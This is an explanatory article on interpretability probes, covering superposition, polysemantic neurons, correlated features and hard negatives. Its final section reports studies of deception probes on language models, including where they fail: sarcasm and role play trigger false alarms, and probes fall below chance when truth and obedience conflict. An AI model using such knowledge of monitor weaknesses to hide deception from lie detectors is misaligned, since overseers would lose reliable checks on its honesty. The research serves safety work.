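# Polysemanticity and feature overlap in interpretability probes

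## Probes, features and neurons

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether the network represents some property of its input. The property might be that a text is in French, that a word is a verb or that a name belongs to a politician. If the classifier can predict from the activations alone which inputs have the property, the activations carry information about it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2016, and it has become a standard tool of interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally.

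Probe results are easy to misread because the researcher picks the property and labels the examples, and the network may not sort its inputs the same way. Misreadings are most likely when the property is rare, overlaps with other properties, or is broader or narrower than the category the network uses. They arise partly from how probes work and partly from how networks fit many properties into a limited set of numbers.

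### Activations and neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and computes new lists from these, layer by layer. The numbers it computes are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both read from a running total called the residual stream and add their output back to it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the stream after a layer as the stream before that layer plus the outputs of the attention block and the MLP.

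Inside the MLP, a matrix first turns the stream's numbers for one token, x, into a longer list. A nonlinear function σ then acts on every entry of that list separately, and a second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream:

a = σ(W_in x + b_in)

MLP output = W_out a + b_out

Common choices for σ are the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the GELU, a smoother version of it. A neuron is one entry of the list a, just after the nonlinearity. Some authors use the word for any coordinate of any activation, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for these entries. In newer models such as Llama 3.1, the MLP multiplies two lists together entry by entry before the second matrix, and a neuron is one entry of the product.

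The smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has a residual stream of 512 numbers per token and six layers of 2,048 neurons each. The largest has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers of 16,384 neurons each.

A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, but the field has no agreed definition. For Gurnee and colleagues, it is an interpretable property that most people would recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and wrote with the last in mind, which is roughly a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. A network might rely on a category for which people have no word, and that category could be a feature for Elhage and colleagues but not for Gurnee and colleagues.

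### Training and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects examples and gives each a label z, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is not. The network processes every example, and the researcher records the activations a at one layer. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The probe predicts that the property is present when the score s is above a threshold, usually zero. The most common way to train such a probe is logistic regression, which converts the score to a probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of −[z log q + (1 − z) log(1 − q)], where z is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. This penalises confident wrong predictions most. Training the probe does not change the network. The probe often has access to all the activations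 in a layer. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons, which shows whether a few neurons are enough to predict the property.

Some properties belong to a whole text rather than a single token. For these, a researcher can average each neuron's activation over the text and train a probe on the averages, but the averages don't show whether a neuron fires on all French words or only on French nouns.

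The researcher then scores the probe on examples that it did not see in training. Every prediction falls under one of four counts. True positives (TP) are cases where the property is present and the probe detects it, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are cases where the probe reports a property that is absent, and true negatives (TN) are the correct rejections. From these come

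precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's detections that are right, recall is the share of real cases that it finds, and F1 is high only if both are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test tokens are French, and a probe marks 120 tokens as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.82. Its accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 96%, but this means little because a probe that never marked any token as French would reach 90%. F1 does not count true negatives, the non-French tokens the probe correctly leaves unmarked. Raising the detection threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall.

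Gurnee and colleagues, whose study supplies many of the standard examples in this area, used F1 as their main measure. They trained probes on seven language models from the Pythia suite, made by the research group EleutherAI. The seven models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. The probes covered over 100 binary features in ten collections, among them the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, 21 compound terms such as "social security", and facts about people such as their occupation. For each combination of model, feature and layer, the researchers varied the number of neurons the probe could use. The models are small by current standards, and even in 2023 the largest was less than a tenth the size of the best models.

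### How features share dimensions

A probe for one feature can pick up others, and a simple additive model shows how. Elhage and colleagues used it to study small networks trained on artificial data. Each feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a fixed direction wᵢ, a list of m numbers. The activations are the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

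h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

There are d features and m dimensions. A probe that reads along a direction v multiplies v and h entry by entry and adds up the products, written v·h. Putting in the sum for h splits the reading in two:

v·h = (v·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (v·wⱼ) fⱼ

The term with fᵢ is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with v. If there are no more features than dimensions, all the directions can be at right angles, in which case reading along wᵢ gives no interference. With more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. For d features in m dimensions, with directions of length 1, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give d(d − m)/m as the minimum sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of different features. For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 7.5 over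 20 pairs, a typical overlap of about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction.

The harm from feature overlap depends on how many features are active together. For example, three unit vectors lie in a plane, with w₁ pointing right, w₂ 60 degrees above it and w₃ 60 degrees below it. A reading along w₁ gives f₁ + ½f₂ + ½f₃. If only feature 2 is active, the reading is ½, and a threshold at ¾ correctly rejects it. If features 2 and 3 are both active, the reading is 1, the same as for feature 1 alone. No probe can distinguish these last two cases, because w₂ + w₃ equals w₁ and the activations are therefore identical.

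Overlap causes little error when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were sparse, it stored extra features in overlapping directions. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

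### Two features in one number

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension, and Shi and colleagues analyze it in full. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They have opposite directions, so the value along the single dimension is h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as max(h, 0) and f₂ as max(−h, 0).

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
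| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder errs only in the last row, where the features cancel out. A usual measure of recovery is R², the share of a feature's variance that the estimate explains, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance. The mean squared error for f₁ is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so

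R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For features that are active one time in a hundred, R² is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as they get rarer.

A linear decoder does much worse. Its estimate has to be a straight-line function of h, but the right estimates of f₁ at h = −1, 0 and 1 are (nearly always) 0, 0 and 1, which don't lie on a straight line. The best line explains a share of the variance in f₁ equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is exactly ½, and half of each feature's variance stays unexplained however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear probe score does not necessarily mean the feature is absent.

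That limit applies to a linear map that has to return the feature's value. A probe that only has to classify can also use a threshold. If it marks feature 1 as present whenever h is above ½, it is wrong only when both features are active, so at p = 0.01 its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.99. The same stored feature can therefore look half lost or almost perfectly preserved, depending on whether the researcher scores the probe on values or on labels. A threshold stops helping once several overlapping features can add up, as in the plane with three directions.

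Gurnee and colleagues call interference between two features alternating when only one is present and simultaneous when both are. If the features are independent and each is present with probability p, the chance of alternating interference grows in proportion to p and the chance of simultaneous interference in proportion to p². Simultaneous interference never occurs between features for different two-word phrases, because a token cannot end two of them at once.

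Real features are seldom independent, though, and interference between correlated features can help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together got overlapping directions, so "December" in a passage raised the reading for "Christmas", usually with good reason. Part of the score of a probe for "Christmas" on such a network would come from "December". On text that contains "December" but not "Christmas", the overlap would make the probe's readings too high.

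Prieto and colleagues also give a testable definition of superposition. Every feature in the set must have a direction that overlaps with another feature's, and a single decoder must recover all the features with an R² within a stated tolerance of 1. If a linear decoder can recover them, they call the superposition linear. The pair in the table is an example of non-linear superposition for any tolerance below ½, if p is small enough.

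### Polysemantic neurons and rotation

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as Python code and romance novels. A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so they don't prove superposition.

Consider two features and two neurons, where each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate the directions by 45 degrees:

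neuron 1 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

neuron 2 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and adding the two neurons and dividing by √2 gives back f₁ exactly. Shi and colleagues use this same rotation to point out that there is no interference and no superposition. A linear probe on both neurons would be perfect, but a probe limited to neuron 1 would receive only f₁ − f₂. This is the one-dimensional problem from the table again, even though the layer stores both features without loss.

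After the rotation, each feature also has a distributed representation, meaning its direction involves several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition by the evidence needed to show each. Polysemanticity is a property of one neuron and distributed representation is a property of one feature, so a researcher can establish either by studying a single case closely. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, and showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. A layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but a layer can have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons.

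Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy case in which 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Together, the neurons represent 200 features in 100 dimensions, without any feature being spread over several neurons. Because a text is rarely both Python code and a romance novel, later layers can use the context to distinguish the two features that activate each neuron.

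*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) also distinguishes superposition from composition. A network with one neuron for "red" and another for "square" represents a red square with two neurons, but only because a red square has two features. This is composition, and each neuron still has a single clear meaning.

It is unknown how much each of these mechanisms contributes in trained models; Shi and colleagues found no measurement that separates them. Even the extent of polysemanticity is disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples.

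### Why a single neuron may mean something

There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything on its own. The parts of the network write to the stream and read from it through matrices. If we rotate the stream and adjust all those matrices to undo the rotation, the model behaves as before, though every coordinate now holds something else. The architecture does not single out any one coordinate, though what Gurnee and colleagues call quirks of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training, can do so.

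Neurons differ from other directions in activation space because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the choice of axes, researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Two features on the same neuron pass through the same nonlinearity and interfere with each other, while features on separate neurons can vary freely. This is a reason to expect training to align features with neurons to some extent, but it doesn't guarantee that alignment.

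Some evidence suggests that the alignment is real. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied a layer's neuron activations by a random matrix and tested how well single neurons and single coordinates of the result predicted their compound terms. The 50 best neurons in a layer did better than the 50 best random coordinates. Arora and colleagues tested causal effect on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb form when all other units stay at their average values. The set of neurons was about 100 times smaller than the set of MLP output coordinates. The MLP output is the neuron activations multiplied by a matrix, so the choice of axes is the natural explanation, though Arora and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the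 preference almost perfectly.

Because neurons and features often don't match one to one, many researchers have stopped using neurons as the unit of study. They instead use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

### Rarity, overlap and granularity

Even with cleanly stored features, a probe can mislead, because the researcher's labels and the network's features may not match.

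A probe's precision depends on the base rate, which is how often the probed feature occurs in the data where the probe will be used. Suppose a probe finds every case of some feature and wrongly fires on 1% of everything else. On a test set where half the examples have the feature, its precision is 99%. In text where one token in 10,000 has it, each correct detection comes with about 100 false ones, so precision falls to 1%.

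Overlap means that two properties tend to occur in the same inputs. (Overlapping directions are a separate matter, although the "December" example shows that one can lead to the other.) A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random tokens can succeed by detecting people's names in general, because very few random tokens name a person. Gurnee and colleagues use this case to show how much the negative examples affect what a probe learns.

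Granularity is how broad or narrow a feature is. Olah describes a code for coloured shapes with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or red square. A linear probe for "red" works perfectly on this code by adding up the neurons for red shapes. Yet the code has no feature for red, only for particular red shapes. The researcher's labels group these shapes into the category that the probe detects.

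## Choosing labels and negative examples when features overlap

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from the examples labelled 0, so the negative examples shape the result as much as the positive ones do. If the negatives are random tokens, the previous section's probe for politicians' names (is_politician) could succeed by detecting people's names in general (is_person). Gurnee and colleagues point out that if the negatives are the names of other people, the probe can instead succeed by reading a feature for political content in general (is_political), which would also fire on "The Democratic Party".

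Neither probe would look faulty on a test set with the same kind of negatives. The table lists four choices and shows whether a broader feature could be mistaken for is_politician under each.

| Negative examples | Could is_political pass? | Could is_person pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athletes and singers | Yes | No |
| Random tokens | Mostly | Mostly |
| Political parties | No | Yes |
| Political journalists | No | No |

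Political journalists are the most informative negative examples for a politician probe, because they are people and belong to politics but hold no office. A mixture of singers and political parties is weaker, because a probe that adds up "person" and "political" and fires only when both are present would reject all of them but still accept the journalists. However, politicians are probably better known than political journalists, so the probe could detect fame instead.

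### How a correlated feature tilts a probe

The additive model from the previous section, in which the activations h are the sum of fᵢwᵢ over all features, shows how large the effect is. The simplest linear probe to analyse is the difference of class means. Its direction v is the average of the positives' activations minus the average of the negatives'. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, calls this mass-mean probing.

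Let every feature be 0 or 1, and let j be the probed feature. For any other feature i, let pᵢ⁺ be the share of positives that have it and pᵢ⁻ the share of negatives that have it. Feature j is present in all the positives and none of the negatives, so

mean of positives = wⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢ⁺wᵢ

mean of negatives = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢ⁻wᵢ

v = wⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Dᵢwᵢ, where Dᵢ = pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻

Dᵢ is how much more often feature i occurs in examples with feature j than in examples without it. Each correlated feature shifts the probe towards its own direction in proportion to Dᵢ. Because Dᵢ depends on the researcher's dataset rather than on ordinary text, the researcher can change it.

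Suppose 90% of the politicians' names come from political text and 10% of the negatives do. Then D = 0.8 for "political", and v = w₁ + 0.8w₂, where w₁ is the direction for "politician" and w₂ is the direction for "political". A politician's name in a wedding report has only the "politician" feature, and a sentence about tax policy may have only the "political" feature. The table gives the score v·h for all four combinations, first with the two directions at right angles and then with a cosine of 0.3 between them. The last two columns show the scores when D = 0. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of the two classes.

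| Features present | D = 0.8, right angles | D = 0.8, cosine 0.3 | D = 0, right angles | D = 0, cosine 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Politician only | 1 | 1.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Political only | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 1.8 | 2.34 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Threshold | 0.9 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

All four probes classify all four combinations correctly, but the margin is very thin when D = 0.8. With the features at right angles, the score for an example that names a politician outside politics is only 0.2 away from the score for a political example that names no politician. Real activations also contain contributions from many other features. If these act like random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, the tilted probe in the first column wrongly fires on 38% of political examples that name no politician. A probe along w₁ alone, with its threshold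 at 0.5, wrongly fires on 2% of them.

The tilt barely lowers accuracy on a test set with the same 90% and 10% shares, because only one example in ten breaks the pattern. The tilted probe is right 96% of the time and the clean probe 98%.

If the network has no feature for politicians, wⱼ is zero and the formula gives v = 0.8w₂. The probe then detects only political text, but without noise it would still be right 90% of the time. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that probes can also succeed this way on representations built to lack the probed concept. Probes scored about 50%, which is chance, when the concept label was uncorrelated with the label of the network's main task, and their accuracy rose as the correlation increased.

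Weak correlations can matter too if there are many of them. A hundred orthogonal features, each with a D of 0.1, together add a component of length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 to the probe, which is as long as wⱼ.

### What hard negatives repair

A hard negative is an example that lacks the probed feature but has a closely related one. In the politician example, the researcher can add political text without politicians until "political" is equally common in both classes. D is then zero, and the difference of means is exactly w₁.

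This removes the part of the error that came from the dataset, but the directions still overlap because the overlap is in the network itself. In the last column of the table, a political example without a politician still scores 0.3, because w₁·w₂ is 0.3. With the same noise as before, and half of each class political, such examples cause false positives 8% of the time, compared with 42% for the tilted probe with the same cosine and 2% for directions at right angles.

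A few hard negatives change a difference of means only slightly. Replacing 10 of 100 negatives with political ones raises the political share among the negatives from 10% to 19%, which lowers D only from 0.8 to 0.71. Including every kind of confusing example is not enough either. If half the negatives are non-political people and half are political parties, D is still 0.5 for "person", since all politicians are people, and 0.4 for "political", so the probe tilts towards both features.

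Matched pairs are a more thorough solution, when they exist. If each positive example has a partner that differs only in the probed property, D is zero for everything the partners share, including features the researcher never thought of. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses paired data for this reason. Swapping a politician's name for a journalist's in the same sentence keeps the context fixed, but the two names may still differ in how famous they are.

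### Why logistic regression finds another direction

Logistic regression adjusts its weights to classify the training examples, so it takes into account how much the activations vary within each class, whereas a difference of means depends only on the two class averages. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix gives a good approximation to logistic regression and reduces the weight on directions that vary for reasons unrelated to the label. *The Geometry of Truth* proposes this correction for data that resemble the training set, to reduce interference from features whose directions are not at right angles.

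In the example with D = 0 and a cosine of 0.3, the correction changes the probe from w₁ to w₁ − 0.24w₂. A political example without a politician then scores 0.06 instead of 0.3, and false positives on such examples fall from 8% to 3.5%. A classifier can therefore compensate for much of the overlap that remains after adding hard negatives, if the training data contain enough political examples in both classes.

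The correction does not remove the tilt caused by a biased dataset. With D = 0.8 and directions at right angles, the corrected probe is w₁ + 0.33w₂. It gives less weight to "political" than the difference of means does, which lowers false positives on political text from 38% to 10%. But on a test set with the same bias, the corrected probe is right 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the clean probe along w₁. Political context is real evidence in that dataset, so the most accurate probe uses it. A researcher who chooses between the two by test accuracy would therefore pick the corrected probe, even though it partly detects political context.

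The corrected direction also differs from wⱼ, the direction along which the network writes the feature. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call wⱼ the representation vector and the direction that best reads the feature the probe vector. In their illustration, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, but both features can still be read perfectly because each feature's probe vector is at right angles to the other's representation vector.

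*The Geometry of Truth* treats the gap between the two vectors as a weakness of logistic regression. The gap is a weakness for finding wⱼ, but it is an advantage for detecting the feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between a feature's own direction and the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. These directions are the same if the feature is uncorrelated with all others, but can differ otherwise.

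Probes that separate the same classes can have very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model will follow its developer's instructions or its user's when the two conflict. The difference of means, its covariance-corrected version and logistic regression all separated the classes cleanly. But the average absolute cosine was 0.022 between the difference of means and the corrected version, and 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression. The corrected version and logistic regression had a cosine of 0.296. A classifier given only surface features of the prompts scored about 0.80, against a peak of 0.97 for the corrected probe, so the fair baseline for that probe is about 0.80, not chance.

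Overlapping features may not cause all of this disagreement. A layer often has more activations than the researcher has examples, so many directions fit the training data equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on an image-recognition network, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. Logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148.

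A probe with that much freedom can fit chance patterns in its sample. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that least-squares probes without a penalty on large weights concentrate on directions in which the activations barely vary and barely covary with the target. Two checks are whether the covariance with the target along a direction exceeds its standard error and whether it recurs in a separate sample of prompts. A penalty on large weights reduces the problem but does not guarantee that the probe finds the right direction.

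### Correlated features often share directions

The worked example treated D and the cosine as independent, but features that occur together may also have similar directions. Prieto and colleagues found this for whole groups of words in small networks that compressed word lists from Wikipedia passages. The months of the year formed a circle in which each month was close to those it shared passages with, and "Christmas" lay on the December side of the circle. A passage that mentioned all twelve months, such as a calendar, did not trigger "Christmas" because the months' contributions to it nearly cancelled.

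The network's estimates for some words depended almost entirely on context. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the estimates had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages but close to zero when the word appeared alone. The other words improved the estimate in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". In passages that had the context but not the word, a negative constant and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. A linear probe has a threshold but no such nonlinearity for each of the other features, so these passages are the hard negatives to test it on.

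*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) repeats an older, opposite finding from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, that networks store correlated features at right angles and let features that rarely occur together share dimensions. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In real text, a few broad patterns of co-occurrence account for much of the variation, and a network can save space by arranging its features to match them. It does so mainly when compression is severe or when training penalises large weights. When more dimensions are available, the feature directions move towards right angles.

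Those networks only had to reproduce lists of words, so it is unclear how closely language models follow the same rule, though researchers have found similar clusters and circles in them. If language models do follow it, closely related features will usually fall in the second column of the table, with a high D and a positive cosine. Hard negatives would then be most necessary for these features, even though this is the case where they can do the least to repair the probe.

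### How many features a linear probe can read

Interference also depends on how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active on any input and a probe must recover every feature to within an error ε. For non-linear decoders, older results on compressed sensing show that a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. For linear probes, they proved that k² log m is enough, up to a constant that depends on ε, and that about (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires roughly four times as many dimensions with a linear probe, compared with about twice as many with a non-linear decoder.

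The number of dimensions a layer needs grows with the square of k, the number of active features, because small overlaps add up. All k features can push a probe's score in the same direction, so the error is guaranteed to stay below a limit ε only if each contributes less than ε/k. With ten active features and an error limit of 0.5, overlaps must be below 0.05. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, and the largest overlap among m of them is about √((log m)/d). Keeping this below ε/k requires d to grow as k² log m/ε². Since d grows only with the logarithm of m, the total number of features, a layer can still store far more features than it has dimensions.

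In the previous section, a threshold made a linear probe work when two rare features shared one dimension, but thresholds don't solve the problem in general. Garg and colleagues proved that, when k is below √m, the same lower bound holds for features that are either present or absent, even though each probe's output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. The bound is for the worst case, where every probe must be right for every combination of up to k features. A single probe on ordinary text may need much less than the bound.

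Short, simple test sentences can make a probe look better than it is, because few features are active in them. Negative examples should include inputs on which many related features are active together, and combinations of features that did not occur in training. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a straight boundary between two concepts may not stay straight after a network compresses many concepts into fewer dimensions, which is one reason linear probes fail on new combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) tests for such failures by training probes on 10% of all combinations of concepts, such as an object's type and its setting, and scoring them on a different 10%. The probes were more accurate when the image representations were closer to a sum of one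 part per concept.

### What averaging over a text hides

Labels can also be too coarse in position. For example, is_french can label a whole passage, and a probe may be given only each neuron's average over that passage. Suppose a French sentence has 20 tokens, five of them nouns. One neuron has the value 1 on every French token, and another has the value 4 on French nouns and 0 elsewhere. Both average 1 on this sentence and 0 on an English one, so a probe on the averages cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. The probe would do equally well with a neuron for French verbs. Taking the maximum instead of the average does not help, because both neurons still separate French from English.

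Gurnee and colleagues note that researchers cannot know in advance which tokens in a passage a neuron will fire on. Researchers can address this by checking individual tokens to see where the neuron fires. They can also probe a random sample of tokens from the passages, but a neuron that fires only on nouns would then not fire on most of the positive examples.

Averaging also creates overlap that does not exist at any single token. In the previous section's plane with three directions, w₂ + w₃ equals w₁. If one token has feature 2 and the next has feature 3, each gives a reading of ½ along w₁, and a threshold of ¾ correctly rejects both. The average of the two tokens is w₁/2. A text with feature 1 on one token and nothing on the other has the same average, so no probe on the averages can distinguish the two texts, although a probe on single tokens can.

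Long passages cause the opposite problem, because averaging scores over many tokens dilutes a brief signal. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, warn of this for deception probes. If ten tokens of a 200-token reply contain a lie and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05.

### Measuring whether a probe matches its concept

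Because test accuracy can hide a tilt, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for better measures. They began by building a deliberately wrong probe for ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. To do this, they first trained an ordinary probe, for example for horses, ran it on images without horses, and collected 50 that it misclassified as horse images. They then trained a second probe with these 50 images as its positive examples, so none of its positive examples contained a horse.

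Across the 148 kinds of object, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two types of probe was 0.62. For comparison, ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The 74% figure supports this, but the cosine is weaker evidence because the ordinary probe selected the images. A new probe trained on images that score high along a direction will tend to point the same way, whatever the ordinary probe detects.

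Their other measures do not have this problem. For "hard accuracy", they replaced the background of every test image with a random one that did not contain the object. A horse probe that relies on pasture should fail on these images. They also calculated what share of the evidence for an object came from the part of the image it occupies. The table compares three ways of training a probe: logistic regression, the difference of means, and a method that uses outlines of the objects to make the probe respond where the object is.

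| Training method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence within the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5, so the two common methods lost nearly all their advantage over chance when the background changed. Part of the loss may come from the images, since a horse pasted into an unrelated scene is also unusual input for the network. But the probes trained with outlines were tested on the same images and lost far less. They started from a much lower accuracy, though, and even for them, less than a quarter of the evidence came from within the object, so none of the methods produced a probe that matched its concept well.

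A further measure, augmentation robustness, compares the activations before and after a change that should not matter, such as turning the image grey or mirroring it. If Δz is the change in activations and v has length 1, the score is the average of

1 − |v·Δz| / |Δz|

The measure is 1 if the change leaves the probe's reading the same and 0 if the activations change only along v. For new backgrounds, logistic regression scored 0.938 and the outline method 0.990. Almost any random direction would also score close to 1, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it would be nearly at right angles to Δz. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing probes than for deciding whether a single probe is good enough.

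Larger training sets improved the ordinary classifiers but not the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that if 99 of 100 positives share a misleading feature, the one exception hardly moves the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to account for that exception. Hard negatives therefore work best with a classifier, unless there are enough of them to bring D close to zero.

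For text, the equivalent of changing an image's background is changing the context, for example by using wedding reports that mention politicians and political news that doesn't. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest making probes for language models insensitive to spelling mistakes, capitalization or the language of the text.

### Deception probes

Lying and deception are hard to probe for because a model's false statements tend to come with other features, such as role play, fiction, sarcasm or an instruction to say something untrue. A probe that detects any of these may appear to detect lying.

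Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes on harmless replies, all labelled honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, one using instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other using role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. The probes wrongly reported deception in 87% to 100% of cases involving sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" or actors reciting a dishonest line. The rate was below 36% for replies that translated or paraphrased a dishonest line and for replies in the role of an alien. For replies in the role of a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role play reported deception in 96% of cases and the other probe in 4%.

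These probes do not isolate an intention to deceive. The low rates for translation and paraphrase are harder to interpret. These replies often surround the dishonest line with neutral remarks, and Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole reply, which may have hidden some high scores on the dishonest line.

Whether the peasant is a false positive depends on the definition of a lie, so the researcher has to decide on one before choosing negative examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a false statement in character as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They reason that users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. Under this definition, a probe is right to fire on a medieval character's mistaken belief, though it would be wrong by the standard of Gupta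 and colleagues.

The study by von Klinski and colleagues uses 15 characters, five each from the real world, history and fiction, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. Three language models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 replies. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true reply above a random false one. It is 1 for perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 if the ranking is completely reversed.

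In this first version of the data, the instruction to play a character accompanies every false reply and no true one, so D in the tilt formula is 1 for role play. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built a second version, in which both replies to a question follow the same instruction to play the character, and D for that instruction is 0. In a third test, the true reply disobeys the instruction and the false one obeys it. For example, the model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The other half of the test demands round brackets, so the shape of the brackets doesn't indicate which reply is correct. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

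| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
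| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt performed almost as well when the instructions became identical, as the formula predicts, because the prompt could not distinguish the replies in its training pairs either. Two other probes fell below chance. Removing a useful feature can only lower a probe's score to 0.5, so these two must have relied on something that now correlated with the wrong label. The likely candidates are obedience and probability, because in the second version the false reply follows the instruction and is the one the model was more likely to give.

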